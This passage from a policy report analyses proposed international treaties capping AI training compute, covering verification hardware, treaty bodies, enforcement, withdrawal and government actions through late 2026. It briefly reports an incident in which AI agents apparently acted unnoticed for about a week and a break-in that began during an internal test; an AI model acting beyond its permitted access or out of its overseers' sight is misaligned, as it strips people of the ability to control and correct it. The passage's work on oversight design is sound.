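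1. Equipment in the developer's data centre creates hashes of the code, data and weights as the chips use them. The hashes reveal nothing about the contents but fix them, so the developer can't substitute something else later.
2. The developer sends the originals in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the hashes and run the inspecting country's tests on them.
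4. Only the results leave the building.

One version uses confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that keeps data encrypted and hidden even from the computer's owner. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a powerful state. Each country would also have to trust the manufacturer, because nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would have to trust that Nvidia's chips contained no hidden functions, as would the United States with Huawei's.

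The other version puts the checking equipment in the network. These devices don't need the most advanced chips, so rival countries could make them together in an older factory and inspect each other's work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and a timestamp for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounted for all this traffic. The method would help only at sites that inspectors already knew about.

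The neutral data centre may be the hardest part to arrange. It would receive some of both countries' most valuable secrets, which would make it a major target for spies. It would also have to be somewhere that neither country could seize it.

Some information would leak even if all the cryptography worked, because inspectors have to know where the chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment. They also raise the possibility that an army could put data centres in shipping containers, have them inspected, and then move them to an undisclosed place. Delaying inspections can also help, because secrets usually become less valuable over time, but a late inspection might find a dangerous model only after its developer had used it. Harack and colleagues see little hope of verifying detailed rules for AI inside weapons.

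Verification could also give governments new powers over their own people. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues worry that it could concentrate information and power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing and require several countries to approve any enforcement through the monitoring equipment. The MIRI draft goes further by covering small clusters and including checks on researchers.

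### How soon the methods could be ready

The major studies agree that inspections, interviews and satellite monitoring could begin soon, and that most of the more discreet technology is unfinished. They disagree about how long that technology would take to finish, largely because they rely on different equipment.

Ansari, who reviewed 20 hardware methods, finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that new functions inside AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work started now, they would be widespread enough between 2032 and 2034. He worries that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would also weaken the tracking system.

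A cap that falls as algorithms improve could be very low by the time new chips can reliably meter computation. If efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five and a half years, an amount a single H100 could perform in 70 days. If a treaty relied entirely on future chips, the first reliable meters could arrive too late.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful because they would attach devices to existing data centres. They think engineers might design and build these devices in as little as several months of concentrated effort, but acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are unclear. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious work.

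Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They describe six layers of verification, three using technical devices and three using people, and believe that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance. States will probably be able to evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their optimism doesn't apply to a cap that a project could break with 80 chips.

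If the cap is low, better devices in known data centres would solve only part of the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first task to become unworkable as the cap falls, and that it gets too little attention in existing proposals. The best remedy is to start tracking chips before a treaty exists, because inspectors may later have to find every chip that is sold untracked now.

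Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with enough access can often replace missing technology. The MIRI draft would therefore start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips and rely on them less as reliable devices became available. This makes early verification possible but puts the most intrusive inspections at the start, when the United States and China trust each other least. A trial beforehand could make those inspections easier. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes. The two governments could test the equipment at one commercial data centre in each country and invite their best hackers to defeat it, before either had to open a military site.

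## The treaty body, enforcement and withdrawal

Inspectors may find a forbidden data centre, but somebody then has to rule that a state has broken the treaty and make it stop. The signatories of the 2023 treaty letter wanted an international commission modelled on the IAEA. To make the rest of their proposal work, the commission would need to:

- keep a register of chips and send inspectors
- rule on suspected violations
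- impose penalties or recommend them to governments
- lower the compute limits as algorithms improve

The IAEA does only part of this. If its board finds that a state has broken an inspection agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. The agency also has little experience changing its basic limits. Its figure for how much plutonium is enough for a bomb has been eight kilograms for decades, because the physics stays the same. An AI commission would have to revise its most important number every year or so, and each revision would cost some company or government money.

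### Who would decide

TAISC would set up an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission as well as its joint laboratory, according to Scholefield and colleagues. The commission would have to enforce TAISC's upper compute limit on both governments and the laboratory. Governments could have a conflict of interest if they paid for both bodies and wanted the laboratory to succeed, so each body would need its own budget and managers.

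*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the Miotti-Wasil draft, leaves states to negotiate its agency later. Until they agreed on one, they would have only the yearly review of the thresholds. The draft sets no voting rule for that review, so a state that disliked a lower cap could argue that it had never accepted the change. The future agency could lower the cap for everyone or remove it, but governments would have to ratify the treaty without knowing who would control the agency.

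In the meantime, states would largely police themselves. They would report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the Security Council, set up a hotline between leaders, and regularly test their plans for stopping a training run or withdrawing a model. These tests would be useful even if the agency were never created. OpenAI took about a week to notice what its agents were doing in July 2026, and a government that had never practised might take longer.

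The MIRI draft creates an executive council that begins with the United States and China, and every decision it initiates needs the consent of both. The council appoints a director-general, who runs a technical body, and either country can veto that body's decisions. Other states can join the council later, and until then it can invite some of them to its debates. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly, and they start with these two countries because no agreement would work without them.

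They also argue that the need for consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It does make formally raising the cap harder, but a government could also weaken the cap by blocking reductions. If efficiency tripled every year, two years of blocking would make the cap nine times as permissive. In an emergency the director-general could lower it immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Drafters could solve the problem of blocked reductions by making the cap fall automatically each year unless both countries agreed to stop it, so that a veto would protect the reductions.

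Other countries would have very little say. The council could ignore their suggestions and amend the agreement for all parties by consensus. Brazil, for example, might join a treaty that limited training and later find that the United States and China had added limits on running models. It could withdraw, but only on conditions so harsh that few governments would accept them.

The related treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives other states much more power. A conference of all parties would elect ten of the council's 15 members, and the other five seats would go to the permanent members of the Security Council, who would have no veto. A majority could order an inspection or change the compute limits, but any single party could block an amendment to the treaty itself. Smaller countries would probably prefer this version, but the United States and China would have to accept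 that eight other governments could send inspectors into their data centres.

Any of these bodies would have to deal with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which most governments don't recognise as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

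### Certification and trade

Robert Trager and others would make trade restrictions the main penalty. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting common standards of AI regulation. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A country that refused to regulate its developers could lose customers for its AI products and access to foreign chips.

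Exclusion from the certified market could work well against a mid-sized exporter. The organisation would need no army and could act without the Security Council, and each new member would enlarge the market and make exclusion more expensive. But the penalty's effect depends on which countries join first. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to stop buying from most of the leading AI companies, which might hurt those countries more than it hurt the United States.

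Customs officers would also need to recognise the banned products. A chatbot subscription from an uncertified country is easy to identify, but it is much harder to tell whether engineers used a forbidden model to design a car. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer considered a comparable ban on goods made with certain chemicals but not containing them, and concluded in 1993 that it was not feasible. The plan by Trager and others covers only civilian AI, so an army could build a dangerous model without its country losing the certificate.

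Relying on a network of national AI safety institutes would require the fewest new institutions. Scholefield and colleagues take this approach in their conditional treaty and suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. They also cite a proposal for regional institutes to help countries that can't afford their own.

Each institute belongs to a government, and this is the network's weak point. If the American institute approved an American company's model that the British institute considered dangerous, the British institute could publish its objections but could not stop the company. The network would be good at sharing tests and warnings, but much less able to restrain a government that wanted its own company to win.

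| Design | Who decides | How limits change | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti-Wasil draft | Conference of parties, then a future agency | The agency adjusts them | Report to the Security Council, negotiation |
| MIRI draft | United States and China | Both must agree | Loss of chips, sanctions, possibly force |
| Treaty text from the book's website | Council of 15 | Majority vote | The same as in the MIRI draft |
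| Trager and others | International certifying body | It revises its standards | Loss of certificate and trade |
| Conditional treaty | National safety institutes | The institutes revise the threshold | The state pauses the model |

### Following one suspected violation

Suppose that an engineer tells the MIRI draft's technical body that a warehouse near São Paulo contains 800 undeclared H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for these chips, they could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 36 days. The case could then go through these steps:

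1. The technical body receives the report through a confidential channel. Brazil may not punish the engineer, and other parties must offer asylum.
2. A worried government, perhaps Argentina, notifies Brazil, the director-general and the council. Brazil has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain.
3. If the explanation isn't convincing, Argentina asks the council for a challenge inspection. The United States and China must both approve it.
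4. Brazil has to open the warehouse within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Brazil and Argentina must both accept the inspectors.
5. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of the chips, call for sanctions, or recommend that states use force.

The process up to the inspection could take about a week if the council decided within a day. By then the chips would have performed about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the cap. The timetable would work much less well for a project with 10,000 chips, which could exceed the cap in three days. However, other states would be more likely to notice a site that large before training began.

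Asking Brazil for an explanation first would also give it five days to move the chips. The council can avoid this by ordering an inspection directly, based on intelligence or the engineer's report. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council raised the number, so governments couldn't use them constantly to harass a rival. But a state with hundreds of suspicious buildings could hide a project in one that inspectors never reached.

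If the warehouse were near Shanghai, China could veto the inspection, any finding that it had broken the agreement, and any penalty. The United States could do the same for a site in Texas, because the draft makes no exception when a council member is the suspect. The procedure would therefore be weaker against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, than against countries with small AI industries.

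Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by giving both countries all the information that the technical body receives, so that each can draw its own conclusions. After a Chinese veto, American officials would still know about the warehouse, and they would probably treat it as evidence of cheating. They could respond with sanctions or withdraw from the agreement. Under the draft, each side would therefore learn of possible cheating by the other, but the two countries would have to settle the dispute themselves.

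### Force as a last resort

Article XII of the MIRI draft would allow any party to take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These could include sabotage by hackers, the seizure of chips and military attacks on data centres, and could target a state that had never joined. Except in an emergency, the party would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

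The article also restricts such attacks. An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. The attacker could not use the attack to take territory or replace a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate or treat a justified attack as aggression.

The obvious objection is that this could start a war. Bombing a data centre in another country is an act of war, and that country may not believe its AI project was dangerous. Suppose a strike would certainly destroy the project but had a 5% chance of leading to a nuclear war. The attacking country's leader might order it if they thought the project had a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If the other country's leader put that chance at 1%, they would see the strike as an unprovoked attack, and the two countries could end up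 at war even though both leaders were sincere.

Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force when they feel threatened enough, whether or not a treaty mentions it. They think spelling out the consequences makes deterrence more effective, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. In their view, the threat must be credible even to a government that wrongly expects superintelligence to benefit it. They stress that military action should come only after diplomacy has failed.

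Their argument is strongest for a small project in a country that the major powers could isolate, and much weaker for a project in the United States or China. The precedents they cite are the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Iran still answered the 2025 strikes by firing missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar, and a nuclear-armed state could do far more damage.

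The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when "an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen. A training run is neither an armed attack nor a sign that one is about to happen, and a new treaty cannot override the Charter. Even if it could, a country outside the treaty would not have promised to tolerate strikes.

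The article's safeguards depend on the same council as the rest of the agreement. An inspection would need the approval of both the United States and China, whereas either could decide alone to attack. The council would review the attack afterwards, but if the attacker were a member, it could block a finding against itself. The draft also treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Even a secret run to train a weather model could therefore give another state a pretext for an attack, although destroying the data centre would hardly be proportionate.

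Drafters could reduce the danger by requiring an inspection, or a refusal to allow one, before any military action. They could also rely more on withholding chips, which requires no military force. The MIRI draft would already deny non-parties the right to own large groups of AI chips. Cutting off supplies would hurt a state that depends on imports, but it would work slowly against one that already had a large stock.

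### When the treaty starts to apply

The Miotti-Wasil draft would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, even if neither country had a large AI industry. If the United States and Iceland ratified first, American companies would have to give up models above 10²⁴ FLOP while Chinese companies could keep theirs.

The American government would anticipate this and wait for China, and China would wait for the United States. They could solve the problem by ratifying on the same day, and the low requirement would let them start without waiting for anyone else, but the clause itself gives them no incentive to join.

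At the other extreme, the nuclear test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. All 44 took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. The treaty opened for signature in 1996. The United States and China have never ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The test ban has still had some influence. Its organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and between 2000 and 2025 only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. An AI treaty that never entered into force would probably achieve less. The established nuclear powers could stop testing because they already had working weapons, but a company that stopped training larger models would give up the product it expects to sell next.

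A rule for AI could lie between these two extremes. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled. Negotiators could measure shares of AI computing power instead, but would have to choose the required share carefully. If one country had 70% of the world's AI chips and another had 15%, the first alone would supply the two-thirds share. To make the second country's ratification necessary, the treaty would have to require more than 85%. It would be simpler to name both countries and require a modest number of others to ratify.

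### Leaving the treaty

Both drafts let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, so the condition does little to prevent withdrawal. The Miotti-Wasil draft requires six months' notice and an explanation, and the MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice.

Six months' notice would give other governments time to negotiate or prepare sanctions, but the departing state could also use that time to build data centres and collect training data while obeying the cap. Once the notice period ended, a state with 100,000 H100s could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and match the largest training runs of 2025 in about five months. The Miotti-Wasil draft does not require a state to give up its chips before it leaves.

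The MIRI draft would require a departing state, during the notice period, to hand over or disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. If the state later tried to build superintelligence, other states could still take action against it under Article XII. Scher and colleagues include these conditions because one country's departure could set off a new race.

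It is hard to imagine a major power complying. A government that left because it feared for its survival would not first surrender the computers that ran its banks and hospitals. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its programme despite UN sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this case and suggest stronger ways to make withdrawal difficult:

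- The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that let either country permanently disable the other's chips.
- Chips could need regular licences from several countries, so that they would stop working if those countries refused to renew them.
- States could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left.

The switches would be the fastest but also the most dangerous. In a crisis, each government might want to disable the other's computers before the other acted, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could disable either side's. Licences would leave more time for talks, because the chips would keep working until the current licence expired. Data centres abroad would need no new technology, but few armies would put their computers where a foreign government could take them.

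Nuclear arms control is not an encouraging precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of unlimited duration that banned most of their intermediate-range missiles. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking the treaty, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the limits. A treaty between two main powers can end when either of them no longer wants it, even if its duration is unlimited.

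### How earlier treaties have performed

The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others in the journal PNAS, which Scholefield and colleagues cite. Hoffman's team collected 224 studies of the effects of treaties covering trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security, and pooled the results of the 82 they considered higher quality. They found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. In the other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties more effective.

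This supports adding trade penalties to an AI treaty but doesn't prove that they would work. Trade treaties give each government something it wants, and a government that breaks one can expect its partners to raise their own tariffs. The benefit of a ban on large models is safety, which is harder to see. The states that accept strong enforcement may also be the ones that already intend to comply, in which case enforcement would explain less of their compliance.

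Individual treaties can also differ greatly from the average. An AI treaty would resemble only a few of those in the study, and four well-known agreements suggest more specific lessons.

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty gives members without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology and materials, under IAEA inspection, in return for not building weapons. The treaty has 191 parties and gets much of the credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low, although India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built weapons. The MIRI draft copies this bargain by letting members use AI chips under supervision and denying them to everyone else. The offer would attract countries that import chips, but the United States already has them. The nuclear treaty can also still be useful after a few failures, whereas Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence could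 be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for challenge inspections than the MIRI draft. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours, so the suspected state and a few allies cannot block it. Even with a council of two, this rule would allow an inspection that only one member wanted. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, though inspectors on ordinary inspections have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 chemical weapons factories that states declared. A factory is easier to identify than a forbidden training run, because the chips used for training can also run a permitted chatbot.

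The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of leaving inspections for later. It entered into force in 1975 without an inspectorate, and complaints go to the Security Council. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Members later negotiated an inspection protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Miotti-Wasil draft would run the same risk by postponing the creation of its agency. AI inspectors would at least have specialised chips to trace, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant.

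An AI treaty with a falling compute cap would have to tighten its limit repeatedly, and the Montreal Protocol shows how to do this without a new ratification each time. Its members can speed up the reduction of a chemical the treaty already covers if two-thirds vote in favor, including most developing and most developed countries. The change then binds every member, including those that voted against it. Members used this procedure several times in the 1990s, and the world has since phased out almost all of the original ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, though governments would find it harder to accept. Manufacturers could replace the ozone-depleting chemicals with substitutes and keep selling refrigerators, and no army lost an important weapon. A company held below the compute cap might have no substitute for a larger model, and its government might fear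 that a rival was secretly training one.

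## What governments have done since 2023

The one request in the 2023 treaty letter that governments could have met within days was for a working group to draft a blueprint for the treaty. The British summit that opened on 1 November produced a declaration instead. Three years later, after several declarations, governments are still discussing whether to create an international institution for AI.

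### Four summits

At the first summit, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Both the United States and China signed. According to Computer Weekly, the signatories saw "substantial risks" in deliberate misuse and in unintended problems of control, two of the three dangers named in the treaty letter. In a passage reprinted by IT-Online, the declaration gives developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe. But it only encourages them to be open about their plans, and no government promised to check.

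Governments agreed to meet again in South Korea and France, but the declaration didn't create a working group to draft a treaty. Britain asked Bengio, the letter's best-known signatory, to lead a scientific review of the risks, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The report may still help bring about a treaty, because negotiators would need an agreed account of the risks.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 had more practical results. Leaders agreed to link their national AI safety institutes in a network. According to a UK government press release, the institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor safety incidents. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed that "severe risks could be posed" by AI that helped terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's list of countries that endorsed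 this statement does not include China.

The ministers also planned to work out thresholds beyond which a model's abilities would pose severe risks. This plan was the closest the summits came to the treaty letter's idea of a limit, although the thresholds would have been based on capability instead of compute. More than two years later, governments still referred to capability thresholds without specifying them.

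In Seoul, sixteen companies made a separate promise to set their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Anthropic was one of the sixteen. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. That decision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, but no government could hold Anthropic to it because it was voluntary.

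Safety then stopped being the summits' main focus. The third, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and the fourth, in New Delhi a year later, the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, France formed a coalition of countries on AI's environmental effects. The Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025) quotes a minister who wanted Norway to adopt AI faster and was concerned about its energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's main statement, which was non-binding.

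The New Delhi summit also ended with a non-binding declaration. During the summit, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath called for Britain to lead a moratorium on the most advanced models. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he complained that nations were competing for investment from the companies they needed to restrain. He also noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Only governments could meet that condition, and those at the summit did nothing to meet it.

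### The Council of Europe convention

One agreement from this period is a treaty, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The first-day signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

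Parties to the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights and don't undermine democratic institutions. For example, if a government used software to decide who received housing benefit, it would have to assess the risks and give people a way to challenge the decision. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can apply the convention's rules or deal with the risks in some other way.

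The convention's exceptions exclude most of what the treaty letter was about. It doesn't apply to national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. Research on systems that aren't yet in use is also exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights or democracy. The convention therefore wouldn't stop a company from training a model of any size, or an army from doing so in secret.

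It does require each party to consider whether it needs to ban or suspend uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. This resembles a red line, but each government decides for itself which uses to rule out.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would be hard to extend with a later protocol on frontier models, mainly because it was written to protect individuals from decisions made with AI. It has no inspectors and no procedure for limiting what developers build. States that wanted a compute cap would have to negotiate almost everything from the beginning, and they would have to do so with China, which took no part in drafting the convention.

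### The United Nations bodies

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others can discuss it. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can set rules or inspect anything.

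The closest precedent is the climate panel that governments set up in 1988. Four years later they adopted the UN climate convention, partly because of the panel's first report. The AI panel could help lead to a treaty in the same way. However, climate scientists could rely on decades of temperature records, while an annual report on AI may be out of date by the time diplomats read it.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, the panel warned on 21 September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. The next day António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his last address to world leaders as secretary-general. On 23 September Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and called for common standards for testing models and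 better disclosure of incidents.

The Security Council is much more powerful than the panel or the Dialogue because it can impose obligations on every UN member. It has imposed none on AI developers, and any of its five permanent members could veto an attempt to do so.

### The statement of September 2026

Governments gave their most direct support for anything in the treaty letter on the same day as the panel's warning. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a one-page statement on the website of the Finnish president's office. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The statement has 22 signatures, including two from Finland, and some reports wrongly give this as the number of countries.

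The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

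The institution in the third request would do much of the work proposed for the treaty letter's compliance commission, but it would call a meeting of states rather than enforce a limit. If a company trained a model that could shut down a power grid, the states would meet to discuss it, but the statement doesn't commit them to any further action. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text isn't binding, sets up no agency and doesn't define the thresholds.

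The sponsors differ on where the institution should sit. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer something like the IAEA inside the UN, according to SBS's Korean report *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*. He wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it involved the UN. Støre was more interested in the G7 and G20, which he considers more focused.

The signatories include Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Türkiye. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, said in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that he joined because the risks cross borders and the safeguards must too. But few of these countries build frontier models. Of the twelve language systems in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s table, only the Canadian one comes from a country whose leader signed. The EU's rules cover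 the French one and any American model offered in Europe, so von der Leyen's signature matters more than most.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India didn't sign the statement, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The sponsors had tried to make signing easy by not asking anyone to slow down AI and by leaving the statement open for others to join.

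Two critics wanted faster action from national governments. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls from world leaders but asked every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and bar those that failed basic safety requirements from its market. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, was harsher in cash.ch's German-language report *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that people are losing control of the companies, not the technology. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already use computer crime laws and European AI rules to threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions.

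Spielkamp is right that the July break-in was already illegal without a new treaty. But existing laws are much less useful for preventing break-ins than for punishing them, because prosecutors act after the damage. These laws also can't stop a government from building a dangerous system for itself.

### The Paris Call and the plan for a G20 compact

Seven weeks later, Britain, France and Japan joined a different text, which the French presidency named the Paris Call. On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and online, including Bengio and the heads of several AI companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts six countries and ten companies.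 The Dutch list of countries is probably more accurate, because a Paraguayan newspaper report, ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), places leaders of the same nine countries at the meeting.

The Paris Call is more detailed than the September statement. Governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". The inclusion of internal use matters because the July break-in began during an internal test.

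Other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company can decide that an evaluation is inappropriate. Governments will look into whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents "would help". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, which co-organised the 2025 call for red lines, said the Paris Call lacks teeth.

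The American Treasury secretary attended, but the United States didn't sign. Google and Meta didn't either, although both had signed the voluntary White House accord in September. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both, so a company can choose the set of promises it prefers or make none.

Britain wants a broader agreement next. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards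 before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

The G20 includes the United States, China and India, so the compact could reach the countries missing from the September statement. But it would hardly be a treaty, because G20 agreements aren't legally binding. The G20 also works by consensus, so each of those countries could weaken the text without being obliged to follow it.

Burnham relied on a letter from the institute, which found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he conceded the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Britain has some expertise to offer in the meantime. Its institute's budget is roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, according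 to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

| Step | Who joined | Binding? | Closest component of the treaty letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No | None |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Limits, but on capability and never defined |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Some governments with an institute | No | Joint laboratory, as shared research only |
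| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Yes | None |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | No | None |
| September 2026 statement | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | Compliance commission, as an idea to explore |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nine countries, nine companies | No | Compliance commission, as shared evaluation |

None of these steps limits training compute or creates a laboratory where countries would build models together. They also don't provide safe APIs, though the September signatories want to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. Governments have made the most progress on testing and reporting, which burden the leading companies least.

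### Bills that would oblige a government to seek a treaty

Some legislators want to force their governments to go further. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's campaign group, drafted the bill. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to superintelligence, and would require Britain to work towards an international ban.

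The bill defines superintelligence by its effects. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the term covers a system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This definition avoids arguments about how intelligent a machine is, but it might cover much weaker systems than the name suggests. In November, attackers using AI tools forced some of the British work and pensions ministry's services offline. A minister could argue that an AI agent able to do this alone would meet the definition by circumventing the authorities, though its developer would reply that a good hacking tool isn't a superintelligence.

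Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both houses asked Burnham to support the bill, but that the government said a ban was not the right approach. Few bills from individual members become law without the government's help. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for the second reading of Sobel's bill, the first debate on a bill's principles, and described further progress as unlikely. Five days after that date, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described an upcoming debate, led by a Welsh member, as the first on the subject, which suggests that the Commons had not debated Sobel's bill.

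In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the legislation they had announced. Their companion bills would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the government had a safety review in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both bills are in committee, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026).

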